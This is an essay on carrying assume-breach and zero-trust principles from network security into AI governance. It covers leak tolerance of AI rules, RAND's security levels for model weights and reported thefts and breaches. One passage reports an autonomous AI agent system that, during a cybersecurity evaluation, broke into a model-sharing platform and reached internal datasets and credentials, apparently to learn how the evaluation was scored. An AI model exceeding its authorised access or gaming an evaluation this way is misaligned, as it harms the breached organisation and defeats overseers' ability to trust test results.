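# Assume-Breach and Zero-Trust Principles in the Design of AI Governance

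## Perimeter security, zero trust and the assumption of breach

Assume breach and zero trust are linked principles of network security. To assume breach is to design a system on the premise that an adversary already has, or will get, access to what the system protects. Zero trust means treating no user, device or organisation as trustworthy by default and checking each request for access on its own. Security engineers developed both principles for company and government networks after guarding the network's boundary proved inadequate. AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company commitments that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. Applying the same premise to AI governance would mean writing rules on the assumption that AI models, the records of their use and confidential submissions to regulators will all leak.

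A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it over enormous quantities of data and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Training a leading model is expensive, but anyone who copies the finished file can run the model without repeating that work. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing power it takes is called inference compute. Answering one question takes little inference compute, but running thousands of copies around the clock takes a lot. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the leading edge of capability.

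### The perimeter and its failure

Perimeter security means guarding the boundary of a network and trusting what is inside it. Its main tool is the firewall, which sits between an organisation's private network and the outside and lets only certain kinds of traffic through. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the firewall's rise to around 1990. By then organisations had large networks, some with tens of thousands of machines, and were connecting them to the internet, which the Morris worm had severely slowed in November 1988. Firewalls appealed partly because most administrators could not manage to configure every machine securely, and a firewall let them concentrate their effort in one place.

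Engineers recognised the weakness of perimeter security early. Bill Cheswick, who built an internet gateway at AT&T, wrote in 1990 that it made a crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre. Four years later, a workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee on the internet's technical design, recorded the worry that firewalls made people careless about the machines behind them. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares perimeter security to a castle with a moat and a single guarded gate, where anyone who gets inside can move freely. An intruder who has taken over one unimportant laptop can use it to find and take over a machine with wider permissions, and repeat the process until they reach something valuable. Security engineers call this lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document of the US National Institute of Standards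 and Technology (NIST), says perimeter defences are insufficient because they do not hinder lateral movement once an attacker is past the boundary.

Some attackers never have to cross the boundary. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) describes Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, and who therefore had the clients' passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He set up a laptop that let his partners download reports automatically, and they kept using it for two years after he left the job. They stole about 30,000 identities and caused direct losses of at least $2.7 million. Neither his employer nor the bureaus noticed. A customer, Ford Motor Credit Company, found the scheme when it looked into its bills and complaints from consumers. A stronger firewall would have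 done little, since the thieves had working codes, but they might have been stopped if somebody had checked again in 2001 whether those codes should still work.

Meanwhile the boundary was getting harder to find. Employees worked from home or from other companies' premises, business partners needed to reach internal systems, and firms moved applications onto rented servers. Paul Simmonds, a former security chief at the drug company AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the company's perimeter enclosed 137,000 active network addresses. The firewall had about 2,500 undocumented rules, and he did not know what they were for.

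### From the Jericho Forum to BeyondCorp

Simmonds helped to found the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs named after the biblical city whose walls fell down. They had been meeting informally since the summer of 2003, and Howells's *World without frontiers* dates the official founding to January 2004. They used the word "de-perimeterisation" both for the dissolving of the network boundary, which was happening whether or not anyone wanted it, and for their own programme. In the May 2007 version of its eleven "commandments", the Forum asked for protection fitted to the particular asset at risk, arguing that an asset is generally easier to protect from close by. It also wanted every device to be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. Firewalls could stay as basic protection, but the perimeter would shrink until it enclosed a single asset.

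The Forum also took the idea further with an example from the cash trade. Some cash machines hold their banknotes in a canister that stains them with ink if a thief forces it open, which makes the stolen notes worthless. Jon Measham of Royal Mail's research group used the example in a 2001 paper, to which Spencer and Pizio also trace the term "de-perimeterised". Measham argued that a defender should consider what the loot is worth, and to whom. A bank that can spoil stolen notes does not need to fortify its machines so heavily, so it can use lighter ones and put them in more places. The nearest equivalent for data is encryption, which makes a stolen file useless to a thief who lacks the key.

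John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave the approach its lasting name, zero trust. In a 2010 report, he argued that security professionals had taken trust, an idea from human relations, and applied it to machines, where it doesn't belong. A packet, the unit in which data crosses a network, carries claims about its sender that nothing in the packet can prove. He therefore proposed dropping the distinction between trusted and untrusted networks. Organisations should secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give each user only the privileges the job requires, and inspect and log all traffic. He replaced the profession's slogan, "trust but verify", with "verify and never trust", because in his experience the old slogan had meant trusting a lot and verifying very little.

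Spencer and Pizio find little new in Kindervag's account and note that he credits the Jericho Forum in a footnote. They also find his history selective, because he presents the chewy centre as something a generation of professionals had wanted, when Cheswick had coined the phrase to describe a problem. The early defenders of the perimeter were therefore not naive. They put their limited effort where it seemed to do most good, though that judgement became less sound over time. The Jericho Forum regarded its case as won by 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced its closure on behalf of its parent body, The Open Group, and called de-perimeterisation an established fact.

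Google provided an early large-scale working example of zero trust. The BeyondCorp website, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, dates the project to Operation Aurora, a highly sophisticated attack in 2009, after which the company began to rethink how its employees reach internal applications. BeyondCorp puts those applications on the public internet behind a proxy that handles every request, and an engineer in a coffee shop goes through the same checks as one in the office. Ward and Beyer follow one request to the company's code-review tool. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it. The engineer logs in with a password and a second factor and receives a short-lived token. An access control engine then confirms that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a company-managed machine in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level, which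 can drop if, say, the laptop lacks a recent update. The engine repeats these checks on every request and refuses any request that fails one.

Google switched users over gradually. Software on employees' machines simulated the new restrictions, and a user became eligible to move only after 30 days in which the new rules would have allowed more than 99.9% of their traffic. Ward and Beyer report that large groups moved with no effect on their productivity. They give no figures on intrusions before and after the move, so the paper is good evidence that a very large company can work this way, but little evidence of how much safer it becomes.

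### NIST's definition and its model of access

NIST published its reference definition of zero trust in August 2020. Rose and colleagues define it as a collection of concepts for reducing uncertainty in enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network regarded as compromised. Least privilege means that a user who needs to read a file gets permission to read it but not to change or delete it. Per-request means that approval given yesterday, or for a neighbouring file, does not cover today's request. Assume breach is the premise that the network is compromised. NIST includes this premise in its definition of zero trust, which helps to explain why people often use the two terms interchangeably.

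In the access model that goes with the definition, a subject, which may be a person, a program, a device or some combination of them, requests access to a resource, such as a database or computing power. A policy decision point and a policy enforcement point stand between the two. The decision point assesses how certain the subject's identity is, whether that certainty is enough for this resource, whether the device is secure, and whether circumstances such as time or location change the answer. It then grants or denies the request, and can later revoke access. The enforcement point opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection.

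The implicit trust zone is the area behind the enforcement point, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint is trusted without further checks. In a perimeter network, this zone covers the entire interior. Rose and colleagues illustrate it with an airport, where passengers go through security screening and then wait near the boarding gates among staff and aircraft crew, all of whom are trusted. The screeners cannot apply any further rule to people who have already passed them, so one dangerous passenger who gets through exposes the whole boarding area. NIST's model moves the checkpoint closer to the resource to make the zone behind it as small as possible. In the airport, that would mean a check at the door of each aircraft.

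Even this design leaves a trusted zone, however small, behind every checkpoint, and everyone now depends on the decision point, which makes it a target. NIST lists seven tenets for putting the model into practice and calls them an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. Under one tenet, the organisation should collect as much information as possible about its systems and traffic, which creates a store of logs that an attacker may also want. Rose and colleagues apply the tenets only within an organisation or between partners, a limit that matters for anyone who hopes to carry the idea into law. They exclude the anonymous public because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, though it may be able to impose some on people with whom it has a special relationship, such as registered customers.

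### The NSA's principles and a stolen password

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps to protect military and other national security networks, recommended the approach for those networks in February 2021. The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) rests on three principles:

- **Never trust, always verify.** Treat every user, device, program and flow of data as untrusted, and authorise each one only for the least it needs.
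- **Assume breach.** Operate as though an adversary is already present, deny requests by default, and log and inspect every change of configuration, every access and all traffic.
- **Verify explicitly.** Decide on the strength of several attributes, some fixed and some changing, rather than on a password alone.

Assume breach is a premise about the world, and the verification principles listed with it are instructions that make sense if that premise is true. It also affects more than access. The NSA tells defenders to accept that every approval carries some risk, and to be ready to assess damage, contain it and recover quickly.

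The agency's simplest example is a stolen credential. An attacker uses their own laptop to try an employee's username and password, either remotely or by joining the organisation's wireless network. In a perimeter network, those credentials alone are often enough to let the attacker in, and lateral movement can then begin.

In a zero-trust network, the same login goes through more checks. The system gathers the user, device, location and time of the request, along with records of how the user and device have behaved before. A decision engine compares this information with the policy for the requested resource. The username and password are correct, but the organisation has no record of the laptop, so the engine denies access and logs the attempt. The defenders can work out from the log that somebody has stolen a password.

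An attacker who takes over the employee's own laptop, or who is the employee, is harder to stop because both the user and the device pass the checks. The NSA concedes that some compromise occurs in this case. The defence then depends on limiting what each role can reach, dividing the network into segments, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The agency applies the same reasoning to malicious code hidden in a product that the organisation has bought and kept up to date. A perimeter network would trust the product fully, whereas a zero-trust network would give it few permissions and would probably block its attempts to contact whoever planted the code. These are worked scenarios, and the NSA gives no detection rates. It also claims the advantage only for a "mature" implementation, which takes years to build.

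### What it costs to keep up

Some of the difficulties the NSA names are common to any large programme: leaders who will not fund it, administrators who lack the expertise, and users who find ways around the rules. Others come from the design itself. A system that used to make one access decision at the start of a session now makes them continuously. It needs equipment that can make, enforce and record all those decisions, and sensors and data labels that were once optional have to work every time.

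Fatigue is the drawback that matters most for governance. Administrators and defenders may tire of refusing things by default and of behaving every day as if a breach were under way. The NSA warns that if they slacken, the benefits shrink or vanish, so commitment has to last as long as the system does. Spencer and Pizio add that a security team that works from mistrust ends up in an adversarial relationship with its own colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with a finding from safety science that organisations become more reliable when they resist blaming individuals for errors.

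Many US federal agencies have been slow to complete their plans for zero trust. An executive order of May 2021 gave agency heads 60 days to draw up the plans. More than five years later, in November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the plans of 22 civilian agencies. Its report, *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), found that five had addressed the selected federal guidance on planning and 17 had not fully done so, partly because of limited staffing and funding. This finding covers only planning, and agencies were putting zero trust into their systems during the same period.

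Zero trust takes a lot of planning. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts 152 activities into five phases, and 91 of them are needed to reach the defence department's target level. The guidelines are voluntary, and the NSA now describes zero trust as augmenting perimeter defences. Rose and colleagues had also expected most organisations to use a mixture of the two.

The NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) warns that adversaries increasingly use AI to automate intrusions from start to finish, and it keeps assume breach among its key principles. In *What is Beyond Zero?*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports that some experts already doubt zero trust is robust enough for such conditions and describes a successor idea that Google backs.

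## What the two principles mean when applied to AI rules

A lawmaker who wants to apply the two principles has to know which rules depend on something staying secret. A rule is leak-tolerant with respect to a particular secret if it still serves its purpose once that secret becomes public. Applying this definition requires specifying both the rule's purpose and the secret, because the same rule can remain effective after one secret leaks but not after another does.

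The term is not established in AI law, but cryptography has long had a similar idea. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow his principle need to keep only the key secret, and they can change it if they suspect a leak. Many AI rules depend instead on keeping a model's weights secret, and a developer cannot change weights that somebody else already holds.

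A rule that fails the test may still be worth having. A law that requires strong security at AI companies can't do anything about a model that has already leaked, but it might prevent a leak for years. The test measures only how much lawmakers could still rely on if prevention failed.

### A premise and a rule about access

In AI governance, assume breach is the premise that someone has obtained, or will obtain, a model's weights, the logs or the filings. A government that accepts this premise can still choose among different responses, such as rationing computing power, getting public software patched sooner or stockpiling vaccines.

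Zero trust is a rule for whoever decides on requests for access. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides these decisions into who gets access, to which part of a model, and what they may do with it. A member of the public might only send questions to a model, while an outside auditor might also inspect its weights. This closely fits the idea of least privilege. A government could insist on such checks even if it believed that every company's weights were perfectly safe, because some customers lie. Accountable Tech (2023) and two other advocacy groups used the name differently, for a "Zero Trust AI Governance" framework directed against self-regulation by AI companies.

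The difference between the principles matters most after someone steals a model. A thief who runs the copy on their own machines sends the developer no requests to refuse. Zero trust can then govern only what the thief still has to request from others, such as rented chips. Assume breach remains useful because it concerns what a government should have prepared before the theft.

Defence in depth is a third idea, which means stacking several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses the common comparison to slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat that slips through a hole in one slice meets the next. But several layers may depend on the same secret. According to Zhang, developers who have kept a model's weights can still update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the system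 down after launch. All four measures work through servers that the developer controls, so a thief who copies the weights escapes all of them, and a regulator who counted them as four separate layers would be mistaken.

Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital with good backups recovers faster from a cyberattack whether or not the attackers used a stolen model. Leak tolerance is narrower because it is a property of one rule in relation to one secret. A rule could pass the leak-tolerance test and do nothing for recovery. In NIST's zero-trust document, Rose and colleagues also treat resilience as separate, saying that organisations need resiliency practices as well for zero trust to be effective.

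An AI company can run its own network on zero-trust principles, and the NSA primer is meant for that kind of work within an organisation. This makes theft less likely but doesn't affect what a regulator can do after a theft has succeeded.

### Six rules under three kinds of leak

Under staged access, a developer opens a model to progressively wider groups while it studies the risks. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists a legal duty to stage access among the government's options. A training-compute threshold imposes legal duties on any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. The table's entries are inferences from how each rule works, since nobody has measured them.

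| Rule and its job | What remains if weights leak | What remains if logs leak | What remains if filings leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export controls on weights:** keep a model from certain foreign users | Almost nothing for the leaked model; control over later models | Nearly all of it | Nearly all of it, though licence applications may show thieves where to look |
| **Staged access to a model:** widen use as the risks become clearer | No stages for the leaked model; lessons from early testing | The stages, though outsiders see what testers tried | The stages, though test results may reveal dangerous abilities |
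| **Training-compute thresholds:** pick out developers who owe extra duties | The original developer's duties; people who modify a copy may fall below the threshold | All of it | All of it |
| **Confidential incident reports:** tell a regulator what went wrong | Reports about the developer's own service, none about stolen copies | The reports, which outsiders can now compare with the logs | What the regulator already knows; later reports may be less frank |
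| **Usage monitoring by the developer:** spot misuse and stop it | Monitoring on the developer's servers, none of copies elsewhere | Monitoring, though misusers may learn what triggers it | Monitoring, though any description of its methods helps misusers |
| **Know-your-customer rules for compute:** establish who rents large amounts of computing power | Most of it, because running many copies still takes chips | The checks, though evaders may learn what attracts attention | The checks, though impostors may reuse leaked identity papers |

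Recent US export controls on weights show how that rule works before a leak. An export control requires a licence to send a listed item abroad, and US law also requires one to share some items with foreigners inside the country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that created a control category for the weights of certain closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally abolished the category on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

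In between, the Commerce Department tried a direct order. A letter of 12 June 2026 required the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered access by any foreign person, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department authorised release to specific trusted partners and later withdrew the controls altogether, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

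The order cut off foreign users because Anthropic controlled access to the models, but it also cut off everyone else. If a thief abroad had already had a copy of Fable when the order arrived, Anthropic would have cut off its paying customers while the thief kept using the model, and the order would have lost its purpose for Fable. The government could still have prosecuted anyone within its reach who passed the copy along, and it could still have controlled Anthropic's next model.

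Leaked logs would do the export control little harm. They might show which foreigners had used a model, but the company would still need a licence. Leaked licence applications could lead to greater harm, because they may name the organisations that want to hold a copy of the model and describe how they would guard it. The leak would leave the rule intact at first, but a thief could use the applications to choose the weakest organisation and steal its copy, which would defeat the rule. Each column of the table covers only one leak, so several rules look sturdier than they are.

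Know-your-customer rules for compute hold up much better when weights leak. The US rule of November 2026 pushes suppliers towards such checks, although it is formally an export control on chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold counts linked data centres together, and the rule also applies if a centre changes its use after the chips arrive. A data centre can hardly comply without finding out who owns its customers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely.

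The duty applies whichever model the customer runs. If a frontier model leaked tomorrow, the supplier would still need the same licence and the data centre would still have the same reason to check its customers. The duty would not reach someone who already owned enough chips or who needed only a few copies of the model. How many people that includes depends on how much computing a useful attack takes. Other inference controls have the same limit.

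If a data centre's logs leaked, competitors would learn who rented how much computing, and an evader might learn how much one can rent without attracting attention. The checks would still continue. Leaked customer files would do more damage, because an impostor could present another firm's registration papers as their own. The data centre would then have to require further proof that a thief could not copy from a file. This resembles the NSA's answer to a stolen password, in which a device check can still stop an intruder who has the password.

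Confidential incident reports have almost the reverse weakness. A developer whose weights are stolen can still report on its own service, but a leak of its reports may hurt it commercially and expose flaws it has not yet fixed. The regulator would still know what it had learned, but the company's lawyers would be more wary of reporting the next incident.

### Where the network analogy fails

A company that discovers a stolen password cancels it and issues another. Cryptographers have taken this kind of recovery further. *On post-compromise security* examines communication with a party whose secrets an attacker has already obtained. It formally defines the security guarantees that are still achievable under some conditions and shows that protocols can meet them. *How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, compares protocols by how soon they recover. In a protocol that can recover,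 the intruder can exploit the breach for only a certain number of messages before the channel "heals".

Once model weights are stolen, nobody can make the copy stop working. A defender can change a stolen password because they still control the system it opens, but a thief who copies the weights has the model itself. Training a better model or patching the hosted version does not change the copy. Kembery and colleagues point out that people can share a downloadable model worldwide, and that one bad decision about access could pose a threat indefinitely. A stolen copy may still lose value as newer models overtake it.

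Nothing dependably spoils stolen model weights the way an ink canister spoils stolen banknotes, since encryption does not help if the thief also takes the key or copies the weights while a machine is using them. Some researchers hope to build protection into the model or the chips, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists modification-resistant models and tamper-resistant hardware among the field's unsolved problems. Even a model that nobody could modify would keep whatever harmful abilities it had when it leaked.

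A separate difficulty is that no government controls AI the way an owner controls a network. The owner can set one policy for every machine, which is why NIST confines its tenets to an organisation and its partners. NTIA warns that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build powerful models do not restrict publication of weights. Kembery and colleagues make the same point about access in general, and note that countries with different approaches can undermine one another's rules. A rival state may even want a leak. A company can dismiss staff who help an intruder and report them to the police, but no authority has comparable power over states.

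A network administrator may refuse every request by default and owes outsiders no explanation, but a government, even at home, needs a legal justification for refusing people access to a technology. Some commenters cited by NTIA argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers the publication of model weights. Other legal scholars dispute this. Either way, denial by default has far greater drawbacks in government policy than in network administration, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

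The analogy also hides a difference between reading a record and altering it. Reuel and colleagues define the purpose of security as ensuring the integrity, confidentiality and availability of AI systems. Reading a secret file breaks confidentiality, while changing it breaks integrity. If an intruder reads a developer's report of a dangerous malfunction, the report is still true and the regulator can still act on it. But the regulator may approve a dangerous system if the intruder deletes the malfunction from the report, even though nothing has become public. The same distinction applies to model weights, which an intruder may copy, or secretly change while the developer keeps using them.

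All three leaks in the table are losses of confidentiality. A rule could withstand all of them and still fail if somebody tampered with its records. Measures against tampering can also conflict with measures against leaks. Giving copies of a log to several independent bodies makes it harder to falsify, because an intruder would have to change every copy, but each new copy is another place the log can leak from. How many copies a regulator wants will depend on whether it fears forgery or exposure more.

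### Open-weight models as a hard case

An open-weight model seems to fall outside the definition, because there has been no breach. The developer published the file on purpose, and the people who download it have done nothing wrong. But the developer has lost the same four controls that Zhang lists and cannot recall the model, just as if it had been stolen. Khawam therefore argues that export controls can reduce the risk after publication only if governments apply them at chokepoints that users cannot easily go around.

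The definition covers this case because it depends on what has become public, regardless of how. The first column of the table therefore applies to published models as well as stolen ones. Export controls do almost nothing about either, and checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power work equally well for both. A government can learn a good deal about leak tolerance without waiting for a theft by seeing which of its rules have any effect on models that are already free to download.

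*The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the US control category of 2025 excluded models whose weights were publicly released. The exclusion may have been sensible for an export law, since requiring a licence to send abroad what anyone can download achieves little. It also meant that the law covered only models that developers still controlled in practice. If a thief had posted one of those models online, it might have remained a controlled item legally, but anyone could have downloaded it as easily as an open-weight model.

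Publication and theft still differ in ways that matter to the choice of rules. A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first and may hold it back. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025, and Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological risks. A thief takes whatever is on the server, which may be an unfinished model with no safeguards. Publication also happens openly, on a known date, whereas a theft may stay secret, in which case only the thief gains the model and the regulator does not know that its rules have stopped working.

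The law also treats the people who host or use a model differently depending on whether its weights were released openly or stolen. Respectable companies will host an open-weight model and build products on it, but would presumably refuse one they knew to be stolen. Governments can therefore also control open-weight models by acting against the hosts. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, describes a dispute in 2026 over whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese open-weight models. The Treasury Secretary said that sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Liability for hosts could remain effective after weights leak, since it falls on businesses that the government can find. It would not reach someone who runs the model privately, and for open-weight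 models it would also burden the many people who use them lawfully.

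## Whether leaks are likely enough to plan for

The case for assuming breach in AI governance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable attackers want model weights, logs and filings.
2. The security that protects these assets today does not stop the best attackers.
3. Several organisations hold copies, often for years.
4. Lawmakers should therefore design rules as if somebody will compromise the assets.

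Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, on the grounds that the yearly chance of a leak is tiny or that preparing for one costs more than it saves. The evidence of leaks is also much stronger for some assets than for others. Intruders have broken into government registers several times, but nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's finished model weights.

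### Who wants the assets

Model weights are attractive because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. States have the means to try to steal weights. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations. These figures measure capacity but are little evidence of whether anyone wants to use it against AI models.

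Distillation is better evidence of demand. A developer distils a rival's model by training its own model on that model's answers, which passes on some of the rival model's abilities. The weights never leave the rival's servers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

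If the agencies are right, these firms want what the models can do. But a firm that can get much of a model's ability by asking it questions has less reason to risk stealing the weights. Free open-weight models weaken the motive too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an expert review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models. Distillation also spreads capability without any breach, so a legal duty to report stolen weights would not cover it.

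Criminals have mostly gone after access to AI models rather than the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a tactic that Google's incident responders call LLMJacking, in which thieves steal a company's login tokens for AI models and resell the access. The victim pays for the computing, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day. These thieves do not need the weights, but they may come across them while looking for tokens.

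Some intruders have no use for a model, and a list of likely attackers that included only spies and thieves would miss them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion into the company's model-sharing platform that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The agents reached internal datasets and credentials, though the company found no sign of tampering with public models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

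### RAND's five security levels

The second premise concerns how well developers protect their model weights. Most people in the field now use the scale from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The study lists 38 ways to obtain weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It then defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop.

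| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor login, access logs |
| **SL2** | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
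| **SL4** | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, but for SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that it can. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its model weights through a forgotten second copy.

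RAND's scale already includes both zero trust and assume breach. Each level up to SL4 calls for a more mature form of zero trust than the one before. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, because they may be insiders or may have studied the system longer than its developers have. The people who guard model weights are therefore already supposed to assume breach, whatever lawmakers do.

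RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Its experts largely agreed on what the two lowest levels require but disagreed about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Most specialists judge that today's security cannot stop the best attackers, but nobody has measured this.

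Developers seem to have moved up the scale slowly. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to securing weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* adds that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits, so readers often have to rely on a company's own account of what it has built.

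Whether SL3 is good enough depends on the attacker. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. The companies' case for safety therefore came to depend partly on keeping model weights away from extremists. A company that actually meets SL3 should be able to do this, since RAND includes well-resourced terrorist groups among the attackers SL3 should stop. A determined intelligence service could still steal the weights, and others might later obtain its copy.

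For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what should come first. The leaders gave the highest importance to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, and the paper notes that these states pose threats no single company can meet. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security, which the paper discloses, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The ranking is still informative because national deterrence is not something those firms sell.

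### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year and a half earlier, RAND had written that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues presumably do not count these as thefts because both models got out through people whom the developers had allowed to have them. A regulator would have faced the same problem if the models had been stolen.

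In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, using access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This was much less serious than copying the model's weights, since Anthropic could still cut the group off, but it shows how quickly a list of approved users can fail to keep others out.

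In October the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, published by eSecurity Planet that month, reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. The agents did not obtain weights, source code or conversations, and Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The episode supports the premise of weak security for ordinary business records. It may be slight evidence against that premise for weights, since a company that stores its weights separately from its payroll can lose payroll data without losing the weights.

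The closest case to a confirmed theft of weights came the same month at Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. Criminals broke in twice, and Greig reports that they took billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Two Chinese-language reports, 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, add that the intruders accessed incomplete model weights. According to 杨, these belonged to a small number of customers, whom neither report names. Nothing suggests that they included a frontier model's weights.

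The lack of a confirmed theft of a frontier model is only weak evidence that no state has stolen one. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of never became public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone had put the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 30%, and the chance that such a theft would become public at 20%. Hearing of no theft should lower the 30% only to about 26%. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model, because they would probably try to sell it and so reveal the theft.

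### Copies at suppliers and contractors

A model can be stolen from places other than its developer's own servers. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installation at another organisation that runs its own copy. Each may involve different machines and different people. Ladish illustrates the danger with the F-35 fighter, which many firms helped design. Chinese hackers attacked the less secure firms, used that access to break into others, and stole many of the plans.

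AI companies can be breached through their suppliers, as Fireworks was. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. On 23 October criminals attacked a separate cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and a day later they used that provider to get into Fireworks again. A customer who had carefully checked Fireworks's own defences would have learned nothing about the cloud provider's.

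*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the damage to three customers. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. The coding-tool company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to its coding agents' activity logs. The logs still contained passwords, which the attackers used to get a tampered software extension into Cursor's marketplace cache. The workspace company Notion lost transcripts of users' chats with its AI.

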